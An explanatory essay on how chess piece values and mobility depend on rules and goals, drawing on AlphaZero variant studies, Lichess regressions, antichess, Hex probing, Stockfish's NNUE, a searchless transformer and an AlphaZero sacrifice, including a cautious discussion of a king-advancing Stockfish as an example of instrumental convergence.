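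Muller, in *'ab-initio' piece values*, calls calculating values from move patterns "a tricky business". Pieces in a real game do not stand at random, and some moves are more useful than others. The Chess Variant Pages' *Getting More Data* describes thousands of computer games in which one side had an invented piece instead of its knights. The piece could step one square along a row or column, or jump two squares diagonally. It seemed weaker than the knight, even though it had 5.75 moves on average. The programmer ubdip, in *Comments on piece values*, tried a piece with the king's moves in games played by Fairy-Stockfish, a relative of Stockfish that plays many chess variants. That piece has a quarter more moves than a knight, but with most pieces still on the board its value was almost the same, at 3.12 pawns to the knight's 3.08.

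Pawns fit the pattern worst, because much of their value comes from the moves they would gain by reaching the far end of the board and becoming a queen. Pav estimated a separate bonus for passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on the way. In standard chess, a passed pawn one step from promotion was worth almost exactly as much as a knight, although it may have only one move.

### Giving the pawns more moves

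Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on classical chess and on each of nine variants, using the same settings each time. Each trained version then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. The probing study of AlphaZero estimated piece values by fitting a formula to the output of the value head, while Tomašev and colleagues fitted nearly the same formula to the results of these games. The weights fitted to game results show how much the pieces contributed to winning when AlphaZero played itself, and reflect what the network computes only indirectly.

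| Variant | Change to the rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemating the opponent wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

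The queen moves the same way in all five games, yet its value falls from 9.5 pawns to 5.92 when pawns can step sideways. Since values are measured in pawns, either the queen has become weaker or the pawn has become stronger. The knight, bishop and queen all keep about 74% of their classical value in torpedo chess and about 60% in pawn-sideways chess. We would expect these similar proportional drops if the pawn had gained about a third in value in torpedo chess and two thirds in pawn-sideways chess, while the other three pieces kept their strength.

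The rook falls further, to 64% and 53%. Much of a rook's value comes from attacking weak pawns that cannot get away. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, observed that permanent pawn weaknesses are impossible in pawn-sideways chess, which may be why rooks lose value.

AlphaZero used the extra pawn moves often. In torpedo chess, 28.7% of games included a pawn that promoted with a two-square move. In pawn-sideways chess, sideways steps made up 11.4% of all moves. Taking moves away had less effect on piece values. In pawn-one-square chess, pawns cannot move two squares on their first move, but the other pieces hardly gained value relative to pawns, and the knight, bishop and rook fell slightly. So the estimates do not fit a simple rule in which each added or removed move changes a pawn's value by a fixed amount.

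Stalemate=win changes the goal slightly by counting stalemate as a win. Of the games that had a winner, 37.2% ended in stalemate, although AlphaZero could often have given checkmate instead. The rook's value dropped by almost a pawn, and the other pieces' values changed less. An extra pawn probably became more useful, because it wins some endgames that are drawn in standard chess. Kramnik thought the change had little effect on the opening or middlegame.

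AlphaZero's behaviour suggests that the networks themselves learned these new values. In pawn-sideways chess, it frequently exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns, which would usually be a poor trade in classical chess. Tomašev and colleagues also compared the networks' policy heads by taking opening sequences from the classical network and measuring how much less probable another network made them. The log-probability fell by an average of 2.6 for the stalemate=win network and 24.2 for the pawn-sideways network, though part of the larger fall only reflects the probability given to new moves. These results measure preferences among openings rather than piece values, but they come from the networks' outputs, unlike the table of piece values.

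Self-capture chess reveals more about how AlphaZero values material than the other variants do. Players may take their own pieces, which gives up material without taking any from the opponent, and AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of games. It usually took a pawn, which can open a line for an attack or clear an escape route for the king. About 1% of self-captures removed its own queen, mostly in positions that were already won, where the capture was unnecessary. AlphaZero got the same reward for a slow win as for a fast one and no reward for keeping a queen, and its willingness to give up the queen needlessly suggests that it had no separate preference for material.

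### Crazyhouse and atomic chess

In crazyhouse and atomic chess, the pieces move as they do in ordinary chess, but captures work differently. In crazyhouse, a player who captures a piece can later use a turn to put it back on the board as their own. In atomic chess, a capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and all pieces on the surrounding squares except pawns. A player can also win by blowing up the enemy king.

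*Finding the value of pieces*, an earlier post by ubdip, estimates values for both from Fairy-Stockfish games. For each game, ubdip fitted 100,000 positions with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of piece differences into an expected result:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

The regression used only the positions and the final results, not the engine's own evaluations. It excluded positions that came straight after a capture or promotion, since the opponent might be about to recapture.

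| Piece | Chess | Crazyhouse | Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9.82 | 3.94 | 5.57 |
| Rook | 4.93 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| Bishop | 3.28 | 1.69 | 1.92 |
| Knight | 3.16 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| Pawn | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A queen is worth less than four pawns in crazyhouse, even though it has as many moves on an empty board as in standard chess. According to ubdip, the ability to drop pieces makes weaker pieces more useful and exposes valuable ones to attack. In atomic chess, pawns are worth more relative to other pieces because they survive explosions next to them.

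How much value the queen loses in atomic chess depends on the unit. Pav used games between human players on the chess site Lichess and measured each piece as a rating advantage, where 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. An extra queen was worth about 650 points in standard chess, which turns an even game into odds of about 42 to 1, but 222 points in atomic chess, or 3.6 to 1. The queen therefore lost two thirds of its value in rating points, but it was worth about ten pawns in both games because the pawn's value had fallen as well.

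This differs from the 5.57 pawns from Fairy-Stockfish's atomic games. Part of the gap probably comes from Pav's formula, which has separate terms for passed pawns in atomic chess. These terms lower the value of the ordinary pawn, which raises the value of every other piece when measured in pawns. Human players may also use their queens differently from an engine.

Even in standard chess, estimates of a piece's value can differ by a factor of two depending on the method. In another experiment, Pav had Stockfish play itself from the starting position with one or more pieces missing. By this measure, a queen was worth only about 4.9 pawns and a rook 3.6. Pav found no clear reason for these low figures. The fall in the queen's value from 9.5 to 5.92 pawns in pawn-sideways chess is therefore informative only because Tomašev and colleagues used the same method for both games.

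Removing a piece avoids a problem with studying ordinary games, where players who are already winning tend to have more material, just as they tend to have more mobility in Slater's statistics. Pav adjusted for rating differences between the players, and AlphaZero's two sides used the same network, but neither step removes the effect of a better position.

### Stored values and values that arise from search

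A regression on game results can find piece values even when the player has none. ubdip had Stockfish play with its usual search but a completely random evaluation function, so no part of the program valued a queen above a pawn. A regression on the results of these games gave 5.09 for the queen, 3.56 for the rook, 2.18 for the bishop and 1.83 for the knight. The order is normal, but the values are closer together than usual.

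One reason must be that the search can still find checkmates, and a player with more pieces has more ways to give one. There may also be a less obvious reason. Suppose the evaluation function returns a random number between 0 and 1 for each position. A program that looks one move ahead and has n moves to choose from will find a best number of

n / (n + 1)

on average, which is 0.91 for 10 moves and 0.97 for 30. If it looks two moves ahead, the opponent picks the lowest of m numbers, which averages 1/(m + 1), so the program will tend to choose moves that leave the opponent few replies. A deeper search combines the two effects. It favours positions where the program has many moves and the opponent has few, even though nobody gave mobility any value. (The theorems about power across many possible goals rest on a similar fact, with random goals in place of random evaluations.)

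Mobility can thus influence an engine's play without being part of its evaluation function. This makes it harder to infer a learned preference from moves alone, because AlphaZero and Stockfish both search before they move.

Piece values are more clearly part of a program when it learns them as weights. Droste and Fürnkranz (2008) had programs learn piece values by playing themselves at crazyhouse, atomic chess and suicide chess, a close relative of antichess. The learned values were quite different from standard chess values and surprising in several ways. They generally outperformed the values in earlier programs and publications. The experiments also showed that piece-square tables, which give a piece different values depending on its square, are important in these variants.

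*Temporal-Difference Learning for Dragonchess* (O'Connor, Hoag and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much such learning helps in a new game. Dragonchess is a fantasy game played on three stacked boards. The experiment started with heuristics copied from Stockfish, which play Dragonchess badly without adjustment. One program adapted them with an evolutionary method that varied 14 piece values. Another learned 40 weights from self-play, using a temporal-difference rule like KnightCap's. All the programs searched to the same depth, so their results differed because of evaluation. Against piece values that a person had devised for Dragonchess, the evolved program won 74% of decisive games and the self-taught one won 60%.

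The self-taught program also had weights for the number of frozen pieces and the number of pieces near the kings, so its success was not due to piece values alone. But the comparison shows that the old valuations needed correcting for the new rules, and that results from the new game were enough to correct them.

### Playing to lose

In antichess, a player wins by having no legal move on their turn, either because they have lost all their pieces or because their remaining pawns are blocked. A player who can capture must do so, but may choose which capture to make. The king is an ordinary piece that the opponent can capture, and a pawn can promote to a king.

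Pav expected the pieces to have negative values here, and most of them did. The analysis began with 3.4 million antichess games from Lichess, played between December 2014 and May 2025. Pav took a random position from each game, discarded those where the next move was a capture, and fitted the model

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·(rating difference) + β₂·(difference in rooks) + …

where p is White's probability of winning, with one term for each type of piece and one for whose turn it is. Because ratings measure skill imperfectly, Pav repeated the regression with extra noise in the ratings and extrapolated back to what it would give with no noise. The coefficients below are in rating points. A ply is one move by one player.

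| Piece | Standard chess | Antichess, random moment | Antichess, plies 10–19 | Antichess, plies 90–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | +67.6 | −49.3 | −32.7 | −80.7 |
| Knight | +195 | −37.8 | −38.1 | −101 |
| Bishop | +214 | −58.4 | −67.9 | +20.8 |
| Rook | +311 | −51.0 | −80.2 | +98.2 |
| Queen | +650 | −66.8 | −51.5 | −57.1 |
| King | – | +2.0 | −40.9 | −20.6 |

An extra queen hurts a player in antichess much less than it helps in chess. It changes even odds to about 42 to 1 in chess, but only to about 0.7 to 1 in antichess. In antichess, the position on the board matters far more than material. According to Pav, a large computer search by Watkins established that White wins antichess by first moving the pawn in front of the king one square. Moving the pawn in front of the queen one square instead gives Black an easy win, even though the players have the same pieces in both cases.

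The values of rooks and bishops also change sign during the game. A rook is the worst piece to have in the opening stage and the best one after 60 plies. Compulsory captures may explain this. On a crowded board, a rook or bishop reaches many enemy pieces, and its owner has to take them, often one after another. On a nearly empty board, it has few pieces to capture, so its long range lets the player choose where to put it. Pawns, by contrast, become a greater burden as the game goes on. Pav notes that having only pawns left is especially dangerous because their movement is so constrained.

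These late values come from a minority of games. The median game lasted 47 plies, and the positions from plies 90 to 99 numbered less than 2% of the full sample. In the last third of games of every length, the rook was still slightly harmful, at −32.5. In estimates from Fairy-Stockfish's antichess games, the rook was the only piece with a positive value and the bishop was the most harmful, so the engine games support the conclusion that the rook is useful but not that the bishop is.

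Mobility is harder to define in antichess than in chess because a player who can capture must do so. Suppose White begins by moving the king's pawn one square and Black offers a pawn on b5. White's bishop has to take it. Black then moves a bishop to b7, and White's only legal move is to take another pawn, on d7, even though White's other pieces have free squares. Black must then capture too, but can choose from four captures. Black's larger number of legal moves gives it a real choice here, which it gained by forcing White's moves.

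In antichess, a player who can capture must do so. The positions that Pav discarded are exactly those where the player to move had to capture, and they made up 53% of the sample. In standard chess, the next move was a capture in 25% of positions. Even in the remaining antichess positions, where the player had a free choice, having the move was a disadvantage of 54 rating points on average and 112 in the last third of the game. A player who must move may have to give the opponent a useful choice, or may run out of harmless moves.

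In antichess, a player with no legal moves wins, while having one forced capture may lose the game. A program that counted legal moves would therefore need to treat the count differently in antichess than in chess. A version of Stockfish that plays variants has evaluation terms for mobility and space, and a separate term for the variant being played. Including a mobility term does not settle whether a good antichess program should count more moves as an advantage. The term could still be useful if its weight depended on the captures available and the stage of the game.

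### A Stockfish that advances its king

A programmer changed the goal in a different way, by altering Stockfish's evaluation function to reward moving its king up the board. In ordinary chess this is usually a terrible idea while the opponent has many pieces. The programmer wanted to produce fake games in support of the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which a player brings the king out on the second move.

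With a shallow search, the program marched its king forward at once. With a deeper one, it mostly attacked the opponent first and advanced the king late in the game. It had lost most of its ability to judge material, but it still tried to keep its queen. The programmer guessed that the queen was powerful enough to be worth keeping to support later king moves. The programmer found the behaviour annoying, and the story later won a $100 bounty for a surprising example of instrumental convergence that nobody had built as a demonstration.

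If the account is right, the program did not learn any of this. It had no training on games in which the goal was to advance the king. A deep search could find that the king gets further once enemy pieces are gone, and that a queen is useful for removing them. The queen would then be valuable as a means to that goal, and the search would have to find this again in each position.

The altered program still counted checkmate as a win of unlimited value, so attacking could still be rewarded for reasons unrelated to advancing the king. The programmer agreed that the right next step would be to remove the reward for checkmate, but that reward was in another part of the code. Stockfish with a random evaluation also produced games in which the queen was the most valuable piece, so a queen can be useful to the search without any reward for advancing the king.

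The delay has another possible explanation. If the king can reach the same square by the end of a line of search, the program gets the same score whether it moves the king now or five moves later. It could therefore keep postponing the advance without having calculated that it needed to attack first. A better experiment would remove the reward for checkmate, score earlier king advances higher than later ones, and compare the program with a version that has no reward for advancing the king.

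The record is also limited. The programmer was recalling work from about eight years earlier, admitted to not remembering the details clearly, and thought, but was not sure, that the rest of the evaluation had been removed. A sample game and the code are public, but one game is not enough to tell how the behaviour changes with search depth. The example illustrates how search could create an instrumental value, but it is weak evidence that search did so in this program.

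### Material, choice and the new goal

The value of material depends on the goal more clearly than any other valuation in these games. Most extra pieces help a player who is trying to give checkmate and hurt one who is trying to run out of moves. But some pieces are still useful to a player who wants to end up with none. In a long antichess game, a rook can help its owner lose all the other pieces, as long as the owner can eventually lose the rook too.

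Having a choice of moves seems to keep its value better than material does when the goal changes. Constrained pawns become more harmful late in an antichess game, and rooks become useful once they can move without having to capture. The king partly fits this pattern. It has plenty of moves but a short reach, so it is hard to force through a chain of captures, and its average value in antichess is close to zero instead of negative. But Pav's regression has no term for mobility, and these explanations are based on average piece values. Adding the number of legal moves to the regression, separately for positions with and without forced captures, would test them directly.

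None of this yet supports the claim that networks trained for many different goals learn to value mobility. Tomašev and colleagues trained separate networks, but the goal remained checkmate, with stalemate also counting as a win in one case. Pav's antichess players were human, and the king-advancing Stockfish relied on search. The missing experiment is to train a network on antichess and examine how its evaluation changes with the number of free choices a player has.

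Retraining a chess network on antichess, instead of training one from scratch, would also be useful. If the network stores compiled valuations, it should at first keep treating a queen as an asset, and change only as antichess results correct it. A search that reaches the end of the game would get the new goal right immediately. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) uses similar two-stage training for a milder change. Its network first learns to predict Stockfish's evaluations of ordinary chess, then trains further under a rule that makes repeating the position a loss for White. With antichess as the second stage, saved checkpoints would show how long the network keeps treating a queen as an asset, and whether its valuation of mobility changes at the same time.

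## Networks trained on the results of search: Hex, Stockfish and a chess transformer

The king-advancing Stockfish had to search every new position to find that its queen was useful. A network trained to predict the results of search can store such findings. This happens in a program for the board game Hex, in Stockfish's evaluation network, and in a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that plays chess without search. The network might store a general estimate of how useful options and control are, or many judgements tied to familiar kinds of position.

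### Hex, a game without material

In Hex, two players take turns placing a stone on an empty cell of a hexagonal grid. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain of stones, and White tries to connect the left edge to the right. Stones are never moved or captured, so counting them doesn't help in judging who is ahead. There are no draws, and the first player wins with perfect play.

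In Hex, a player can accumulate connections between stones. The simplest useful one is the bridge, in which two stones of the same colour have two empty cells between them and filling either cell joins the stones. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested an AlphaZero-type program that plays Hex on a 9×9 board for nine patterns from players' guides. Seven help the player who has them: the bridge, three larger patterns in the middle of the board, patterns that guarantee a connection to an edge, and two that decide ladders, which are sequences of forced moves and blocks. The other two are kinds of empty cell that are not worth filling, such as the dead cell, which cannot affect the result whoever fills it.

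The researchers trained linear probes on 2,500 boards for each pattern. As a control, they moved every cell of each board to a fixed random place and fed these scrambled boards through the same network. A scrambled board contains the same information, but cells that were neighbours are no longer next to each other. If the probes could detect the patterns without help from the network's processing, they should do about as well on the scrambled boards. For most patterns they did clearly worse, so the network's processing must have made the patterns easier to detect. The ladder patterns were an exception, since probes detected them easily on both kinds of board.

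Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program could use the patterns. For each of the seven helpful patterns, they built 100 positions in which the opponent attacks the pattern and only the right reply wins. By the end of training, the program could use all seven to win. The AlphaZero chess study had no equivalent tests linking each concept to a decision.

Probes usually detected a pattern best in the final layers when it was already linked to both edges, so that completing it won the game. When the pattern stood alone, they did best in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Recognising a decisive pattern requires information from the whole board, which may take more layers to assemble. Decisive patterns also directly affect the next move, which the network produces at the end.

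Search used the patterns before the network encoded them. The program's search began to choose the right replies about halfway through training, before the policy head did. The probes' accuracy also started to rise only after the first improvement in the tests. One would expect this order from AlphaZero's training. When the search tries the opponent's move into a bridge, it finds that the other cell saves the connection and visits that reply more often. The policy head then learns to predict those visits.

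However, the test positions are so close to the end of the game that a search of 64 positions may find the win by trial, without any stored concept. Lovering and colleagues also note that a program could pass every test by blocking the opponent's nearly finished chain. They did not alter the network's activations, so they could not show that the patterns the probes found caused the right moves.

The program was worse at avoiding useless cells, and still filled them in 25% of the tests at the end of training. Its training rewarded winning, regardless of how long it took. In one position that Black had almost won, most moves had values above 0.98, and the program took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. AlphaZero similarly gave up queens needlessly in won games of self-capture chess. If the Hex program had learned to value connections apart from their effect on winning, it would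 have had a reason to complete the chain.

The network therefore seems to have stored the results of many short calculations, such as the fact that two stones in a bridge are connected. This knowledge extends beyond particular games, since the researchers placed each pattern at many points on the board among random enemy stones. But a bridge is a specific arrangement in which having two options guarantees a connection, and the network can recognise it without a general estimate of what options are worth.

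### Stockfish's evaluation network

Stockfish uses a network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". It has to be fast because the search calls it millions of times. Its inputs are yes-or-no facts about where a piece stands relative to a king, such as whether Black's king is on g8 while a particular piece is on d8. Most of these facts stay the same after a move, so the program updates the first layer's result instead of computing it from scratch. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes a network with only two hidden layers. It was about twice as slow as the handwritten evaluation, but its evaluations were good enough to make up for the lost speed.

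According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, developers trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. Maharaj and colleagues therefore call the network a "search depth multiplier". Suppose the old program searches eight moves ahead and applies its handwritten formula at the end of each line. The network learns to predict the result of that search from the starting position alone. If its predictions were perfect, an eight-move search with the network at the end of each line would be about as good as a 16-move search with the old formula.

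This makes NNUE a clear case of a compiled valuation, but a poor test of whether networks discover human concepts independently. AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games, whereas Stockfish's network learned from scores that, as Ruoss and colleagues point out, came from an earlier version with human chess heuristics. The formula that produced those scores already included material and mobility, so if the network represents them, it may have learned them from the formula.

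Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the neural network in Stockfish 14.1 with the handwritten evaluation, which that version still included. They took 100,000 positions and trained probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. The probes recovered every handwritten concept better from the hidden layer than from the input. Space gained the least and hardly improved, while the score for "winnable" rose more than fourfold.

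The "winnable" term lowers the evaluation in endgames that are hard to win despite extra material, such as queen against rook, or endings where each side has one bishop and the two bishops move on different colours. So the first layer made it much easier to identify positions where extra material is unlikely to be enough to win.

Pálsson and Björnsson predicted each evaluation from the handwritten concepts and measured each concept's contribution by its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to r² over all possible combinations of the other concepts. The shares below are these values divided by their total for each evaluation.

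| Concept | Handwritten: contribution | Handwritten: share | Network: contribution | Network: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 57% | 0.412 | 55% |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 15% | 0.187 | 25% |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 5% | 0.055 | 7% |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 4% | 0.023 | 3% |
| King safety | 0.086 | 9% | 0.019 | 3% |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.8% | 0.002 | 0.3% |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network gives less weight to material than the handwritten evaluation does. But the contributions add up to 1.0 for the handwritten evaluation, which is built from these concepts, and only to about 0.75 for the network. As a share of what the concepts explain, material is almost equally important in both. (The paper also puts the total for the network below 0.5, which does not fit its own table.)

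Mobility accounts for 3% of the variation in the network's scores and 4% of the variation in those of the handwritten evaluation, which programmers wrote to count mobility. The network's low figure therefore does not show that it ignores mobility. Both figures are low because material differs more from one position to the next than mobility does.

King safety's share, by contrast, falls by more than two thirds. The network judged attacks on the king well, so it had probably found another way to evaluate them. In positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, the handwritten one often exaggerated the danger of a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately. The network was better at recognising forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote, some of them several moves away. The AlphaZero study had found similar abilities, and Pálsson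 and Björnsson say it attributed them to training a policy head alongside the value head. Stockfish's network has no policy head, so learning to predict search scores must be enough to produce these abilities.

These results also show why a probe's score is a poor measure of importance. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) found only a moderate correlation between the two.

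Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten evaluation altogether, but later versions gave the network more information in its input. Stockfish 18 added features that directly identify threatened pieces, and Stockfish 19 removed the redundant ones and added features for pairs of pawns. Because the input already identifies threats, as Giraffe's input already includes piece distances, finding threats in these networks with a probe would reveal less about what training had produced.

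### What one piece is worth in one position

A regression gives the average value of a bishop. To find the value of a particular bishop, researchers can remove it from the board and see how far the evaluation changes:

v = E(P) − E(P without x)

Here P is the position, x is the piece and E is an engine's evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Positive scores favour White, so a useful black piece normally has a negative v. If a position scores +50 and removing one of Black's bishops raises the score to +450, that bishop has a v of −400, so it is worth four pawns to Black.

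Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, used Stockfish 17 at depth 20 to calculate v for about 12 million pieces in positions from grandmaster games. This is slow because each value requires one search with the piece and another without it, so they trained small networks on the results to predict v without searching.

The simplest network received only the type, colour and square of the piece, so it valued every black bishop on g7 at 5.39 pawns. A second network also received a summary of the whole board. It valued one such bishop, which faced white pawns on d4, e5 and f4, at 4.53 pawns. It valued another, which had an open diagonal and supported an attack on c3, at 9.50 pawns, about what players usually give a queen.

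The scores for the two bishops are a small network's predictions, not Stockfish's own. The network's average error was 0.65 pawns, so a typical error could not explain a gap of almost five pawns. But access to the whole board reduced the average error by only 16%, from 0.78 pawns. The network had learned some of what makes a piece useful in its surroundings, but it missed much of it. It also had no information about whose turn it was, which matters a great deal when a piece is under attack.

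The open diagonal gives the second bishop more moves, but a piece can also gain value by limiting the opponent's options. In another position, the network rated a black bishop on c6 above three of the four rooks. According to Tang and colleagues, the rooks were inactive and the bishop prevented White from bringing a knight to c7.

When the researchers averaged Stockfish's values by type, knights and bishops had normal values of 3.29 and 3.54 pawns, but rooks were worth only 3.77 and queens 5.14. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because Stockfish's scores reflect the chances of winning. A player who has lost a knight is already likely to lose, so losing a bigger piece instead lowers the player's chances by less than its extra value would suggest. The formula that Ruoss and colleagues use to convert scores into win percentages shows the effect. In a level game, falling three pawns behind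 lowers the win percentage by 25 points and falling nine pawns behind lowers it by 46, which is less than twice as much. The same effect may explain the low values that Pav found for queens and rooks when Stockfish started games without them.

Removing a piece measures how much it adds to the chance of winning, and that contribution shrinks once the result is nearly settled. If pieces had value in themselves, a queen should be worth three knights in every position.

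Removing one piece at a time is less suited to measuring the value of spare options. If either of two rooks could stop an enemy pawn from promoting, removing one makes little difference, so both get a low value even though losing both would lose the game. The same problem arises with the two cells of a Hex bridge, because the owner can still connect after losing either cell but not after losing both. A study of spare options would therefore also have to remove pieces in pairs or larger groups.

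### A transformer that plays without search

Ruoss and colleagues tried to replace the search altogether. They took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing on a single processor. They then trained transformers to predict the scores from a text description of the board. The program uses the network to estimate the expected win percentage of each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

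Their largest network had 270 million parameters. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Fewer than 2% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorized answers cannot explain the result. But training on the results of search did not give the network the full strength of search. In the researchers' own tournament it was rated 2299, against 2711 for the Stockfish that had supplied its training scores. By the standard Elo formula, Stockfish would be expected to score about 91 points in 100 games against it.

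The network had trouble finishing games it was clearly winning. Several moves could fall into the highest band of win percentages, and because its input was only the current board, it might follow one winning plan on this move and another on the next. It sometimes drew or even lost as a result. The researchers solved this by letting Stockfish choose the move when all the best moves had win percentages above 99%. The Hex program wasted moves for much the same reason, because neither network had learned to prefer a quick win.

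Transformers can learn when an extra piece is of little use. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, report that their network detects trapped pieces and fortresses, which traditional engines struggle with. A simple count of pieces would be misleading in both cases. A trapped piece counts in full even though it cannot escape, and in a fortress the stronger side cannot break down the weaker side's defence.

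### Shuffling the starting position

Chess960 is a cleaner test of whether a network has learned general estimates or familiar patterns than antichess or crazyhouse, where a good player has to revise the value of the pieces. The pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, the same for both players, but they move as usual and the goal is still checkmate. A rook or a free square should therefore be about as useful as in standard chess, while memorised openings and many familiar formations are gone.

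According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained drops from grandmaster level in ordinary chess to nearly amateur level in Chess960. The study's own experiments measured something else, which was whether probes could still recognise human concepts. The researchers trained probes on ordinary positions that experts had labelled with six strategic concepts. They then tested the same probes on 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. An outpost is a square deep in enemy territory where a knight is hard to drive away. These are the percentages for the most accurate of their three kinds of probe:

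| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 |

The study gives the overall drop as 10–20%, but its figures show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe. It interprets these drops as evidence that the network had memorised patterns instead of understanding principles. That conclusion is too strong, because guessing would be right half the time, and in the table about three quarters of the probe's average advantage over guessing remains after the change. Some of the loss may also come from the probes, which were trained only on ordinary positions, or from differences in how the experts chose the two sets.

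Probes trained only on Chess960 positions did even worse for some concepts. The study suggests that these positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation is that each of these probes was trained on only about 32 examples of its concept.

The concepts became harder to read with depth, and this effect was larger than that of shuffling the pieces. Accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15, close to guessing. The study describes the later layers as increasingly "alien". But the six concepts concern long-term advantages, which in Hex were also easier to read before the final layers. The network may use these concepts in its early layers and compute the consequences of particular moves in its later ones.

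In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) give a better measure of how well a network's knowledge carries over to unfamiliar sets of pieces. They trained a new network of 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move, after removing every training position that could arise only through promotion, such as one with three white queens. The network still chose a legal move in 97% or more of such positions. In puzzles of this kind it matched Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% in ordinary puzzles. Its knowledge of how pieces move and combine therefore extended beyond the sets of pieces it had seen.

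Whole games of Chess960 were harder. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Its rating relative to those opponents was about 240 points lower in Chess960, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides, which should have made the positions look more normal.

On Lichess, however, where it played both people and programs, the same network was rated 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, and so lose much of the same advantage in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches from whatever position it is given. If they are right, the network does lose strength in Chess960, but human players lose strength for similar reasons.

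The transformer seems to have learned both kinds of judgement. Its grasp of rules and short tactics transfers well, which would be surprising if it had only memorised whole positions. Its judgement over a full game transfers less well, even though pieces, options and space are about as useful as before. So some of what looks like a general valuation in ordinary chess must depend on where the pieces usually stand.

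Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network had never trained on Horde, and it came last in the tournament. But it won 76 of its 250 games as Black and only 31 of 250 as White. The researchers say that, as Black, it learned that captures are advantageous. A more modest explanation is that captures had usually been good in ordinary chess, and the network kept making them in a game where capturing was the goal. Antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces, would separate the two explanations, because a network with the same habit would choose captures that keep it from losing its own.

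## AlphaZero's trades of material for activity and control

On average, AlphaZero's evaluations imply piece values close to the conventional ones, but its games became famous for the material it gave away. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told MIT Technology Review about a game in which AlphaZero offered a bishop and a queen for a positional advantage, and speculated that it benefits from not assigning values to pieces in the usual way. In *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan (2019) examine its games against Stockfish and find that its sacrifices repeatedly aim to make its own pieces more active and to restrict the opponent's. Activity is similar to mobility, but chess players use the word for moves that achieve something.

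### A rook for a knight

In one game from 2017, AlphaZero has White and is two pawns behind after 46 moves. These are the pieces:

| | White (AlphaZero) | Black (Stockfish) |
|---|---|---|
| King | g2 | g8 |
| Queen | b4 | h8 |
| Rooks | d5, f3 | d8, e7 |
| Bishop or knight | Bishop on b3 | Knight on c5 |
| Pawns | a2, f2, g3, h6 | a7, b6, d7, f7, g6, h7 |

Black's queen is in the corner but has the whole diagonal from h8 to a1 open to it. Black's knight attacks White's bishop.

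AlphaZero takes the knight with a rook, and a pawn recaptures. Giving up a rook for a knight loses material worth two pawns at the conventional values, and about 2.6 at the average values that Tomašev and colleagues estimated from AlphaZero's games. The Spectator's *Game changer* (2019) explains the exchange as removing Black's only useful active piece. White's queen then goes to h4, where it threatens both black rooks. The remaining white rook moves to f6, and the queen supports it from f4.

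Black's queen now has two legal moves, and both lose the queen. A pawn takes it on g7, and Black gets only a rook for it on f6. (Sadler and Regan count just one legal move.) Black's king has no legal moves, since its own pieces fill four of the squares around it and White's h6-pawn covers the fifth. Both black rooks have to guard the f7-pawn, which White's rook and bishop attack with the queen behind them. Black can still push a few pawns and move a rook along the seventh row.

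AlphaZero, playing White, has time to advance a pawn to g5, where it protects the rook. This frees the white queen to cross the board and win a pawn on a3. Black then gives up its queen for the rook and resigns four moves later.

Counting each side's legal moves as if it were that side's turn shows how much the sacrifice changed:

| | Before the sacrifice | After White's 50th move |
|---|---|---|
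| Material (White minus Black, in pawns) | −2 | −4 |
| White's legal moves | 45 | 42 |
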